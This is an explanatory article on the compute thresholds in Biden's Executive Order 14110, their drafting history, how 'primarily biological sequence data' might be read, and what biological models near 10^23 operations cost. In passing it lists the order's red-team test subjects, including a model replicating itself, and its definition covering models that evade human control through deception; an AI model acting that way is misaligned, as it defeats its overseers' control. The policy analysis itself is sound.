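# The biological-model and computing-cluster thresholds in Executive Order 14110

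## The order's reporting duty and its three compute triggers

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked it in January 2025. Most of the order instructed federal agencies to write guidance, run studies or hire staff. Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order's Achievements* (2023) counted around 150 such requirements.

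In section 4.2, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their most powerful AI models, and to require owners of very large computing clusters (groups of linked machines that can work on one calculation) to report those clusters. Three compute triggers determined which models and clusters had to be reported. The general trigger covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The biological trigger, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data (strings of letters representing the units of DNA, RNA or proteins), was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The cluster trigger was a speed of 10^20 operations per second.

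### Who had to report, and what

The reporting duty for models applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. They had to give the government information on an ongoing basis, including any current or planned training and the physical and digital protections around it. They also had to disclose who owned and held the model weights, and what measures protected the weights. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds, so anyone who copies them has the model.

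Companies had to hand over the results of red-teaming as well. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to draw flaws and dangerous abilities out of a system. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, 270 days to write guidance for such tests. Until the guidance existed, a company had to report whatever tests it had run on four subjects:

- whether the model lowered the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
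- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and build exploits for them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or propagate itself

Reports on general models therefore had to cover biological weapons too, whatever data the models were trained on. A company training a chatbot with more than 10^26 operations had to report the same biological test results as one training a protein model with more than 10^23.

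Commentators differed on whether companies had to run the tests. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, said that anyone building a model well beyond GPT-4 would have to conduct them. Will Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, said the order explicitly required companies only to share results. Henshall's reading is closer to the text for the period before NIST's guidance, because the text covers testing "that the company has conducted".

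The duty to report clusters applied more widely than the duty to report models, but required less information. It covered companies, individuals and any other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, whereas the model duty covered only companies. The text does not specify whether a university laboratory counted as a company. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Section 4.2(a) did not require them to name the cluster's users or describe what those users trained on it.

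A separate provision, section 4.2(c), covered only foreign users of American cloud services. In it, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Under the interim test for those rules, a model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the general trigger, on a cluster of the reportable size. The test did not include the biological trigger, so a foreign customer could have rented American machines to train a protein model with 10^24 operations without triggering that report.

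Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president influence domestic industry in the interest of national security. Recent presidents had stretched the law considerably. According to Understanding AI, Trump used it in 2020 to get masks and ventilators made, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, still told Henshall that using it to compel disclosure was "very aggressive". He thought a developer could challenge it in court but did not expect one to, because nearly all the companies affected were already working with the government voluntarily.

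The consequences of a bad report were even less clear. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would follow if a model failed its tests. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, believed the government could block the model's release or even order its deletion. Blanchard thought this would be "a stretch" under the Act. Section 4.2(a) imposes a duty to inform the government but does not give it the power to block or delete a model.

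### An amount and a speed

The model triggers and the cluster trigger use different units with easily confused names. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.2 takes one FLOP, and adding 0.7 to the result takes another. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre explained that training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and he compared each step to typing two numbers into a pocket calculator. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Biden's drafters also counted operations on whole numbers, so a developer could not stay below a threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

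FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster works. The H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in a low-precision format, according to Jack Clark (2024) in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The cluster trigger of 10^20 operations per second is a speed and the biological trigger of 10^23 operations is a distance, so it makes no sense to call the first "lower" than the second.

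The general trigger is a total number of operations and the cluster trigger is a rate, so time connects the two. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that a training run gets 40% of an H100 chip's top speed, which leaves 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. Dividing 10^26 by that hourly figure gives 34.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. One H100 would need almost 4,000 years to reach the general trigger, and ten thousand would need about 145 days. A cluster exactly at the cluster trigger, running at its theoretical maximum throughout, would reach the general trigger in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days.

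Journalists mixed up the units from the start. CIO Dive, a trade publication, gave the general trigger as 10^26 operations "per second", and almost a year later ABC News carried an Associated Press story that gave it as 100 septillion calculations each second. A machine that fast would run at a million times the order's reporting threshold for computing clusters. Tulane University's version of the story, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, has the amount right.

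*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the last big training run, on broad data, and leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset). The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Section 4.2(b) has no rule on what to count. This hardly mattered for a company far above or below a threshold, but a company close to one would have had to guess or ask.

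### The exact conditions

Section 4.2(b) sets out the triggers as follows.

| Trigger | Number | Unit | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Amount (FLOP) | None; it covers "any model" |
| Biological | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations | Amount (FLOP) | Training used "primarily biological sequence data" |
| Cluster | Theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI | Speed (FLOP/s) | Machines stand together in a single datacenter; networking of over 100 Gbit/s connects them |

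All three triggers were temporary. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" for reportable models and clusters, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The numbers in the table applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". The Secretary could have changed any of them or replaced computing power with another test without a new order from the president. But Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify, and called computing power a "crude proxy" for what a model can do.

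What policymakers wanted to catch appears in section 3(k), the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model:

- is trained on broad data
- generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its own data, without labels from people
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers of which weights are the main kind
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts
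- performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

The order lists three examples of such tasks. One is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others are enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically discovering vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. A model that fits the definition is still covered if it has safeguards against misuse.

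The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model doesn't mention computing power. Its last condition concerns what a finished model can do, but companies had to report training they were still planning. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before training starts, but a developer can estimate the number of operations from the training plan. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives this as one of the main arguments for compute thresholds, along with the fact that outsiders can verify the number afterwards. A compute threshold, though crude, therefore had some merit as a way to decide who should report in advance.

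The order's text leaves unclear whether a model had to meet this definition, as well as exceed 10^23 operations, to fall under the biological trigger. A model trained only on protein sequences has hardly had "broad data", and its uses lie within one science. The Stanford scholars described the thresholds as applying to dual-use foundation models, which suggests that the model had to meet the definition too. On that reading, the biological trigger would have caught few pure sequence models, perhaps none. Alternatively, the words "any model" in section 4.2(b) can be read literally, so that the number replaced the definition until the Secretary wrote something better. This seems the more sensible reading, if only because the biological trigger would otherwise have had little or no effect on such models.

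### The drafting record

Biden did not explain the thresholds in the order. Within days, the Stanford scholars noted that they could find no reason for making computing power the default basis for scrutiny and no explanation of how the drafters had chosen the values.

On a press call on the day of the signing, a senior administration official said the 10^26 threshold "will not catch any systems currently on the market" and looked ahead to the next generation of models, according to MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO*. Scharre, who attended a briefing before the release, likewise told Henshall that the administration had set the threshold to miss existing models but probably catch the next generation of state-of-the-art ones. GPT-4, the most capable public model of the time, had taken an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold. The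 research organisation Epoch AI found that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that pace, a successor would exceed the threshold in a little over a year.

This is a reason for putting the line between two generations of models, but it is not evidence that danger begins at 10^26, and no official claimed that it was. The reason also does not apply to biology, since Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists a 2023 protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at six times the biological trigger. The official also assured reporters that the duty would not apply to systems "trained by graduate students or even professors", but was speaking of "the most powerful systems in the world" and, in the published accounts of the call, did not mention the lower biological trigger.

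The 10^26 figure predates the order. The Stanford scholars found it in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues on how to regulate the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in an appendix that they did not yet have confidence in any specific regulatory definition.

It appeared again six weeks before the signing, in Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US government. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) suggested security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also wanted owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips to report them to the government. The order's cluster duty is similar, but its threshold is set in operations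 per second rather than chips and is probably higher. At Clark's figure for the H100, 10,000 chips come to 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the order's threshold. Alstott proposed no compute threshold for biological models, although much of his testimony concerned engineered pandemics. His proposals on biology dealt with the companies and machines that make synthetic DNA.

How far RAND shaped the order became a political quarrel. Senator Ted Cruz, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024 and alleged an "outsized role" in the drafting, above all of section 4. By Cruz's account Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing, and a RAND spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz preferred the version in Politico, which had reported in December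 2023 that RAND's senior information scientist and others supplied "substantial" written drafts. (Alstott introduced himself to the Senate as a senior information scientist at RAND.)

Cruz opposed the order and wrote his letter as an accusation, so it warrants some caution. For instance, he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but Alstott had wanted independent assessments before a model's release and the option of holding back unsafe models, and section 4.2 contains neither. The order does resemble Alstott's recommendations on the 10^26 threshold and cluster reporting, which is consistent with RAND having contributed to the text. This does not show that RAND came up with the number, since Anderljung and colleagues had used it in July.

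Later disclosures have identified more of the people involved but given no further reasons for the thresholds. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on documents the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while working in the White House in 2021 and 2022, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help craft the administration's AI policy. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article does not discuss section 4.2 or its thresholds.

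No official explanation for the 10^23 and 10^20 thresholds has surfaced, and neither has the name of whoever proposed them. Outsiders have offered plausible guesses about the biological threshold. Understanding AI interpreted the lower number as a guard against future systems that could predict how to make a virus more dangerous, and CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* noted that it put biological models under closer oversight than general ones. Neither account explains why the drafters set the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one.

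## Which models count as trained primarily on biological sequence data

The 10^23 threshold applied only to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Section 3 of the order contains 33 definitions, including ones for "omics", "synthetic biology" and "watermarking", but none for "biological sequence data" or "primarily". Developers therefore had to interpret both terms themselves.

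### DNA, RNA and proteins as training data

DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. RNA uses the same letters, except that U replaces T. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, each with its own letter. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene from DNA into RNA and then reads the RNA three letters at a time, adding one amino acid for each triplet. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that enables it to function in the cell.

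There are 64 triplets and only 20 amino acids, so different triplets can stand for the same amino acid. A computer can translate a gene into its protein but cannot recover the exact gene from the protein. Most known protein sequences come from this kind of translation. According to Epoch AI, more than 95% of the 252 million sequences in UniProtKB, a large public protein database, derive from DNA records.

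About 97% of UniProtKB's entries come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and 2% come from viruses. Section 4.2(b) didn't distinguish between the two, so a model trained on plant proteins counted the same as one trained on viral proteins.

Developers often train a model on these strings by hiding some of the letters and having the model predict them. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* describes how this worked for ESM-1b, a protein model trained on 250 million sequences. For each hidden position, the model assigns a probability to every possible amino acid. The penalty for that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, and the penalties are added up:

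L = −Σ log p(correct amino acid at position i | visible letters)

A model that gives all 20 amino acids the same probability has a penalty of −ln(1/20), or about 3.0, for each hidden amino acid. The penalty falls to 0.69 if a model gives the correct amino acid a 50% probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total penalty.

A model has to learn some biology to get a low penalty. Amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch once the protein folds, so the letter at one position limits which letters work at another. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* says that ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b, learned evolutionary patterns linked to protein structure using only sequences. Developers can adapt such a model to predict what a mutation does or design new proteins.

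The biological trigger would not have covered a model trained on writing about biology rather than on sequences, however large the model became. BioMistral, for instance, is a general language model trained further on the open-access articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The articles discuss genes and viruses at length, but they are English prose with at most a few sequences in them.

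### What "primarily" could measure

"Primarily" could refer to the share of tokens, the share of separate examples or the share of training compute. Developers usually measure training data in tokens, the pieces that software splits it into before training. A token of English text is typically a short word or part of a longer one, while a token of protein data is usually one amino acid.

Suppose a company trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 4 billion proteins of 200 amino acids each, which it goes through three times, and 1 billion English documents of 1,000 tokens each, which it goes through once. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 2 × 10^23 operations. This is above the biological trigger and far below the general one, so the company has to report only if the model counts as trained "primarily" on biological sequence data.

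| Measure | Proteins | English text | Protein share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4 billion | 1 billion | 80% |
| Tokens in the dataset | 0.8 trillion | 1 trillion | 44% |
| Training compute, in tokens processed | 2.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 71% |

The company would have to report if the measure were examples or compute, but not if it were tokens in the dataset. The token share also depends on how the company encodes the sequences. Each amino acid corresponds to three DNA letters, so if the company stored the same 4 billion proteins as genes, with one token per letter, they would make up 2.4 trillion tokens, or 71% of the dataset.

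It is also unclear whether "data" meant everything a developer had collected or only what the model processed. These amounts can differ a lot. According to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, ESM-2's developers started with about 138 million sequences, grouped them by similarity into 43 million clusters and sampled from the clusters. The model processed only about 65 million distinct sequences.

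The wording of section 4.2(b) favours counting tokens, since "primarily" describes the data and data is usually measured in tokens. Compute would have been the better measure, however, because it is harder to manipulate. Under a token count, a company could add enough text to make it the majority of the dataset, then train on the text once and on the proteins ten times. To get the same result under a compute measure, it would have to use as much computing power on the text as on the proteins, which would double the cost of training.

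It is also uncertain whether "primarily" meant more than half. Epoch AI interprets it as a majority, which is the natural reading when a model is trained on two kinds of data. With three or more kinds, sequences could be the largest share without being a majority, and the order has no rule for that case.

### Models that mix sequences with other data

Galactica-120B, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022, took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included UniProt and RefSeq, two large collections of biological sequences, but consisted mostly of text. Epoch AI concludes that the biological threshold would probably not have applied to it.

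Llama-molinst-protein-7b is a general language model that its developers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins, such as requests to predict a protein's function or design a protein to a written specification. Epoch AI excludes it too, because most of its training data was ordinary text. Even if only the fine-tuning counted, the model would probably fall below the threshold of 10^23 operations, because fine-tuning a model of this size normally takes far fewer.

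For a larger fine-tuning run, the result would depend on whether the run is counted separately or together with the original training. A company might, for example, take a language model trained with 10^25 operations and train it further on protein sequences with 3 × 10^23. The second run alone is entirely biological and three times the threshold. But it makes up only about 3% of the combined total, so the model falls outside the trigger if both runs are counted.

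The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that carried out the reporting duty, defined a training run in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and expressly included fine-tuning. This suggests that a company should judge a fine-tuning run by itself. But BIS left biological models out of the proposed rule, so it never applied the definition to them.

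Structure predictors, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predict a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold's developers therefore needed both sequences and known structures, which are lists of atoms and their positions. A protein of 200 amino acids has roughly 1,600 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each atom has three coordinates. Its sequence is 200 letters long, while its structure takes about 4,800 numbers to record, so most of the data by volume is not sequence.

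Epoch AI includes AlphaFold in its database of biological sequence models. This is reasonable because every prediction starts from a sequence, and the developers also used billions of sequences whose structures nobody had determined. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued that its structure predictor learned primarily from structures.

ESMFold, another structure predictor, combines ESM-2, which learned from sequences alone, with a folding module. Its developers trained the folding module on experimentally determined structures and, according to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, about 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. Whether ESMFold was trained "primarily" on sequences could therefore depend on whether it counts as one model or two.

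Biohub's *ESM3* describes a protein model whose training took over 10^24 operations, ten times the biological trigger, so it mattered in practice whether the model was trained "primarily on biological sequence data". ESM3's developers turned each protein's sequence, structure and function into tokens and trained the model to fill in hidden tokens of all three kinds. If each kind supplied one token per amino acid, sequences would make up only a third of the total. A strict reading might therefore exclude ESM3, even though all of its data describes proteins and it can generate new sequences. Excluding it would make little sense for a rule about biological risk, so "biological data" would have been a safer phrase than "biological sequence data".

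A company can also join a finished sequence model to a language model, so that users can ask about proteins in plain English. If the sequence model took 5 × 10^23 operations to train and the language model took 10^25, the sequence model accounts for about 5% of the combined compute, so the combination is not primarily biological. An American company that had trained the sequence model itself would already have had to report it, but one that had downloaded it from a foreign laboratory might never have had to report anything. Epoch AI found that most biological sequence models are free to download.

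The order's general definitions help somewhat, because they distinguish an "AI model", which is a component, from an "AI system", which is anything that operates wholly or partly using AI. A language model that only sends requests to a separate protein model appears to form one system containing two models, and the triggers would apply to each model separately. If the developers connect the two models with new layers and train them together, it is much harder to say where one ends and the other begins.

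### Training on every known protein without reporting

Epoch AI worked out how much biological data a general model could include without becoming "primarily" biological. It started by adding up the main public protein databases, leaving out parts that it knew to overlap:

| Source | Sequences |
|---|---|
| MGnify | 3 billion |
| Soil catalogue in the BFD database | 2 billion |
| MetaClust | 1.59 billion |
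| UniParc | 596 million |
| Marine catalogue in the BFD database | 292 million |

The total is about 7.5 billion protein sequences, which Epoch AI rounds down to 7 billion. At an average of 200 amino acids per protein and one token per amino acid, 7 billion sequences come to 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically processes around 10 trillion tokens, so its dataset could include every known protein sequence and still be only 14% biological. The company would not have to report the model under either the biological threshold or the general threshold, which is 10^26 operations.

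The gap looks even larger when measured in compute. If 14% of the tokens are proteins, about 1.4 × 10^24 operations go toward training on them, which is fourteen times the biological threshold. A company that used the same compute to train a model only on proteins would have had to report it. For proteins to make up most of the general model's training, its developer would have to train on all of them more than six times while training on the remaining 8.6 trillion tokens once.

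The calculation is rough, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The databases still overlap, and developers usually remove near-duplicates before training, which would make the biological share smaller. But the estimate covers only proteins. Public databases also hold 3.4 billion DNA records, and a single record can be far longer than a protein. If a general model were also trained on all of these records, most of its training tokens might well be biological.

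A bigger uncertainty is whether the mixed model would be good at biology. Epoch AI writes that such models "may match or exceed" smaller, purely biological ones, but doesn't report a test of this. A model that splits its capacity between English and proteins could be worse at proteins than a specialised model trained on the same sequences. But it could be more useful to a malicious user, who could give it instructions in ordinary language. The calculation shows a gap in the trigger's wording, but doesn't show that a dangerous model would have avoided the trigger because of it.

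The drafters could have closed the gap by counting only the operations spent on biological sequences, regardless of what else the model was trained on. Galactica might then have come closer to the threshold, and the 10-trillion-token model would have been well over it. But this would also have covered some general models trained on very little biological data. A model trained with 10^25 operations would reach 10^23 operations on sequences if they made up 1% of its training. Developers of ordinary chatbots would have had to check how many sequences their datasets contained.

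### Whether the model also had to be a dual-use foundation model

Even a model clearly trained on sequences might not have had to be reported, because companies could read section 4.2 as covering only dual-use foundation models, which have broad training data and tens of billions of parameters. This reading makes little difference to the general threshold, because a model trained with 10^26 operations is almost certain to be large and to have broad training data. It matters more for biological models, which are often small, specialised or both.

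In the week of the signing, lawyers at Covington read the reporting duty as applying only to models that present a "serious risk" and "also meet" the technical requirements of section 4.2(b). They found it somewhat unclear how the government would decide what qualified and advised companies to seek guidance. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* also described the duty in terms of the dual-use definition. CNAS (2023) equated dual-use foundation models with "highly capable, general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4", a description that few protein models would fit.

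A good textual argument supports this cumulative reading. Under section 4.2(b), the Secretary of Commerce must set conditions for models subject to the requirements of section 4.2(a), which concern dual-use foundation models. If meeting the threshold were enough to require reporting, the five-part definition of those models would not have affected who had to report. The definition would still have mattered for section 4.6, which uses it to cover models whose weights anyone can download.

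Epoch AI took the threshold to be sufficient to require reporting. It said the order named two categories of model that companies had to report until the Secretary issued an official definition, including biological models above 10^23 operations.

The word "potential" supports this reading. Section 4.2(a) uses it twice, for "potential dual-use foundation models" and for a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The order never defines a large-scale computing cluster, so the numbers in section 4.2(b) are the only way to tell whether a cluster is potentially one. The drafters plausibly meant the model thresholds to work the same way, with any model above the number treated as a potential dual-use foundation model. Companies could then apply the test before training.

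In March 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that the definition of a dual-use foundation model potentially covered "broad biological-design tools" as well as large language models, since some of these design tools could perform many different biological tasks. The argument appears in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, written for a consultation on models with freely available weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency.

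The center's example was Evo, a model whose developers reported that it could work across DNA, RNA and proteins. On this view, a model can meet the "wide range of contexts" requirement with uses only in biology. Evo still fell outside the definition because it had 7 billion parameters and the minimum was tens of billions. The center expected biological tools to exceed this minimum quickly and applied its recommendations to them anyway.

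A model can exceed the compute threshold and still fall below the parameter minimum. At six operations per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter model crosses 10^23 operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens. On the cumulative reading, which requires a model to meet both tests, its developer would have nothing to report, however long the training continued. ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, is well above the minimum, but its developer could still dispute whether data about proteins alone is "broad".

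The definition also covers models that someone "could easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks. Evo is an example of how quickly outsiders can add data that a model's developers left out. As a safety measure, its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that less than a month after Evo's release, others had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them to deliver treatments, so the episode did not show that Evo was dangerous.

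The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security knew of no published evaluation of how much Evo or similar tools would help someone design a biological weapon, so it was unclear whether they posed a "serious risk." This is a practical problem for the cumulative reading, under which companies had to report only biological models that met the whole definition. Each developer would have had to judge its own model's danger without an established test, and could easily have concluded that it had nothing to report. The better reading is that passing the threshold was enough to require a report, although a skilled lawyer could have defended the cumulative reading.

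BIS did not resolve the conflict. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register was "intended to apply to dual-use foundation models that meet technical conditions", which means a model would have to meet both the dual-use definition and the technical conditions. But the binding part of the draft required companies to report "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations and did not mention the dual-use definition. BIS said it would deal with biological models in a separate survey.

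Other federal officials moved away from the order's phrase. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within NIST, asked for advice on the safety of "chemical and/or biological AI models", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024). That category includes structure predictors and models of toxic chemicals, and it doesn't depend on the share of sequences in the training data. It is also too broad to trigger reporting without a further test. The government still had no settled definition more than two years after Biden signed the order. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define the "narrow subset" of biological models that pose risks to society.

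## How large a biological model 10^23 operations describes

A developer that had decided its model was "primarily" biological still had to work out whether training would take more than 10^23 operations. The number of parameters and the number of training tokens, both found in the training plan, usually give a good estimate.

### Estimating training compute

The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

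For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, for two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model that was already above the trigger when Biden signed the order, has 100 billion parameters. Its developers, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, report training it on 1 trillion tokens. They use the same rule of thumb in their own analysis, and it gives:

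6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations

This is six times the threshold. Chen and colleagues had collected about 940 million different protein sequences containing roughly 200 billion amino acids, so training on 1 trillion tokens meant about five passes through the collection. A single pass would have taken 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is still above the threshold.

A small model that processes a lot of data can use as much compute as a large model that processes little, so models of very different sizes can reach the trigger:

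| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion |
| 7 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| 15 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 100 billion | 170 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that the main public databases hold about 1.4 trillion tokens of protein sequences. A model with 12 billion parameters would reach the 10^23-operation threshold after training on all of them once.

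This is a small amount of training for a language model. Epoch AI puts xTrimoPGLM at roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released three years earlier. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Training a biological model at the threshold would take about a third as many.

The number of chips and the length of the training run provide a check on the rule. According to Epoch AI, xTrimoPGLM was trained on 768 A100s, the chip generation before the H100, from 18 January to 30 June 2023. An A100 has a top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in a 16-bit format, so these chips could have performed at most 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time. The rule's estimate is only 18% of this maximum.

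The gap may exist because the chips ran inefficiently or stood idle some of the time, or because the training used more operations than the rule suggests. Epoch AI notes that a preprint from July 2023 described the training as still under way, so the total could be higher than 6 × 10^23. The total is very unlikely to be below the trigger, since the chips would have had to average only 3% of their top speed.

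### What a run of this size costs

By Clark's figures for a run of 10^26 operations, scaled down a thousandfold, one H100 at 40% utilisation in an 8-bit format would need about 35,000 hours to reach 10^23. Many developers train in 16-bit formats, in which the chip is about half as fast and would need about 70,000 hours. At that speed, a hundred H100s could finish the run in a month, and a single server with eight would take a year.

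The table compares the two thresholds for 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, with Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour:

| | 10^23 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 hours | 70,000 | 70 million |
| Time on 100 H100s | 1 month | 80 years |
| Chip rental | $140,000 | $140 million |
| Chip rental with 50% added for failures | $210,000 | $210 million |

The last row follows Clark, who multiplies his estimates by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems. With 8-bit training, all the figures would be half as large.

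Clark's price dates from 2024 and assumes a bulk discount, so a small laboratory might pay more. Before any allowance for failures, the 10^23 run would cost $280,000 at $4 an hour and $70,000 at $1. The cost is similar on older chips. Clark also priced a 10^26 run on A100s at $119 million, assuming 80 cents an hour and 60% utilisation. A 10^23 run on the same terms would cost $119,000.

Real projects can be much less efficient. If all 768 of xTrimoPGLM's chips were reserved for the whole period, the reservation came to about 3 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at Clark's A100 price. That is $400,000 per 10^23 operations, more than three times what his assumptions imply.

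Even so, a research grant could cover $400,000, whereas only large companies and very well-funded start-ups could afford a 10^26 run. On the day of the signing, the administration gave an assurance that the duty would not apply to systems trained by graduate students or professors. That assurance looks doubtful for biology, because a professor with a good grant could have paid for a model above the biological threshold. The duty might still not have applied to such a model, but only because section 4.2(a) applied to companies.

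Chip rental for the final run is also only part of a developer's spending. EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3 and later became part of Biohub, raised $142 million in its first funding round. Its co-founder Alex Rives told Fortune (2024) that the sum "really reflects the resources that we need" for computing. At the prices in the table, training ESM3, which took roughly 10^24 operations, would have cost about $1.5 million, or 1% of the round. Presumably most of the money was for experiments, staff and later models. A company's budget is therefore a poor guide to whether any one of its models is above the trigger.

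### How fast biological models were growing

Epoch AI's 2024 survey is the most detailed early count of models near the 10^23-operation threshold. Epoch collected nearly a hundred biological sequence models from the research literature, benchmark leaderboards, popular downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and two rounds of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest. It plotted training compute for 46 of them, from 2018 to 2023.

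Among the models trained primarily on biological sequences, only xTrimoPGLM, built by the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, clearly exceeded 10^23 operations. Galactica, which was also in the survey, exceeded it too but was trained mostly on text. More than a dozen other biological models, from both universities and companies, were within a factor of ten of the threshold. They included Meta's ESM2 and the Nucleotide Transformer, which was trained on DNA. The survey could easily have missed models that drug companies trained and kept private.

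The drafters may have considered only American biological models when they set the biological trigger. Administration officials had described the general trigger as a line just above existing models, and the biological trigger was also just above the existing American ones. ESM2, the largest American protein model of the time, was trained with somewhat fewer than 10^23 operations. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the figures better than the idea that the drafters overlooked existing models.

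Epoch AI also found that the compute used for biological models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 each year. The many small models in its sample made the overall trend hard to fit, so it fitted an exponential curve three times, after removing the smallest 20%, 30% and 40% of models in each 365-day period. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had no principled way to choose a cutoff, but all three gave similar annual growth factors, between 8.7 and 10.4.

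Epoch AI describes this growth as comparable to that of language models in its main text, but as notably faster in an appendix. The main text is probably more accurate, because a footnote gives about tenfold annual growth for language models. At ninefold annual growth, a developer whose latest model took 10^22 operations would reach the biological threshold with a new model in a little over a year.

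Epoch AI described a different trend a year later, in 2025, when Villalobos and Atanasov announced an expanded version of its dataset with more than 360 biological models. They found that training compute and dataset sizes had risen substantially from 2017 to 2021, before a "relative slowdown." They did not give a growth rate for either period.

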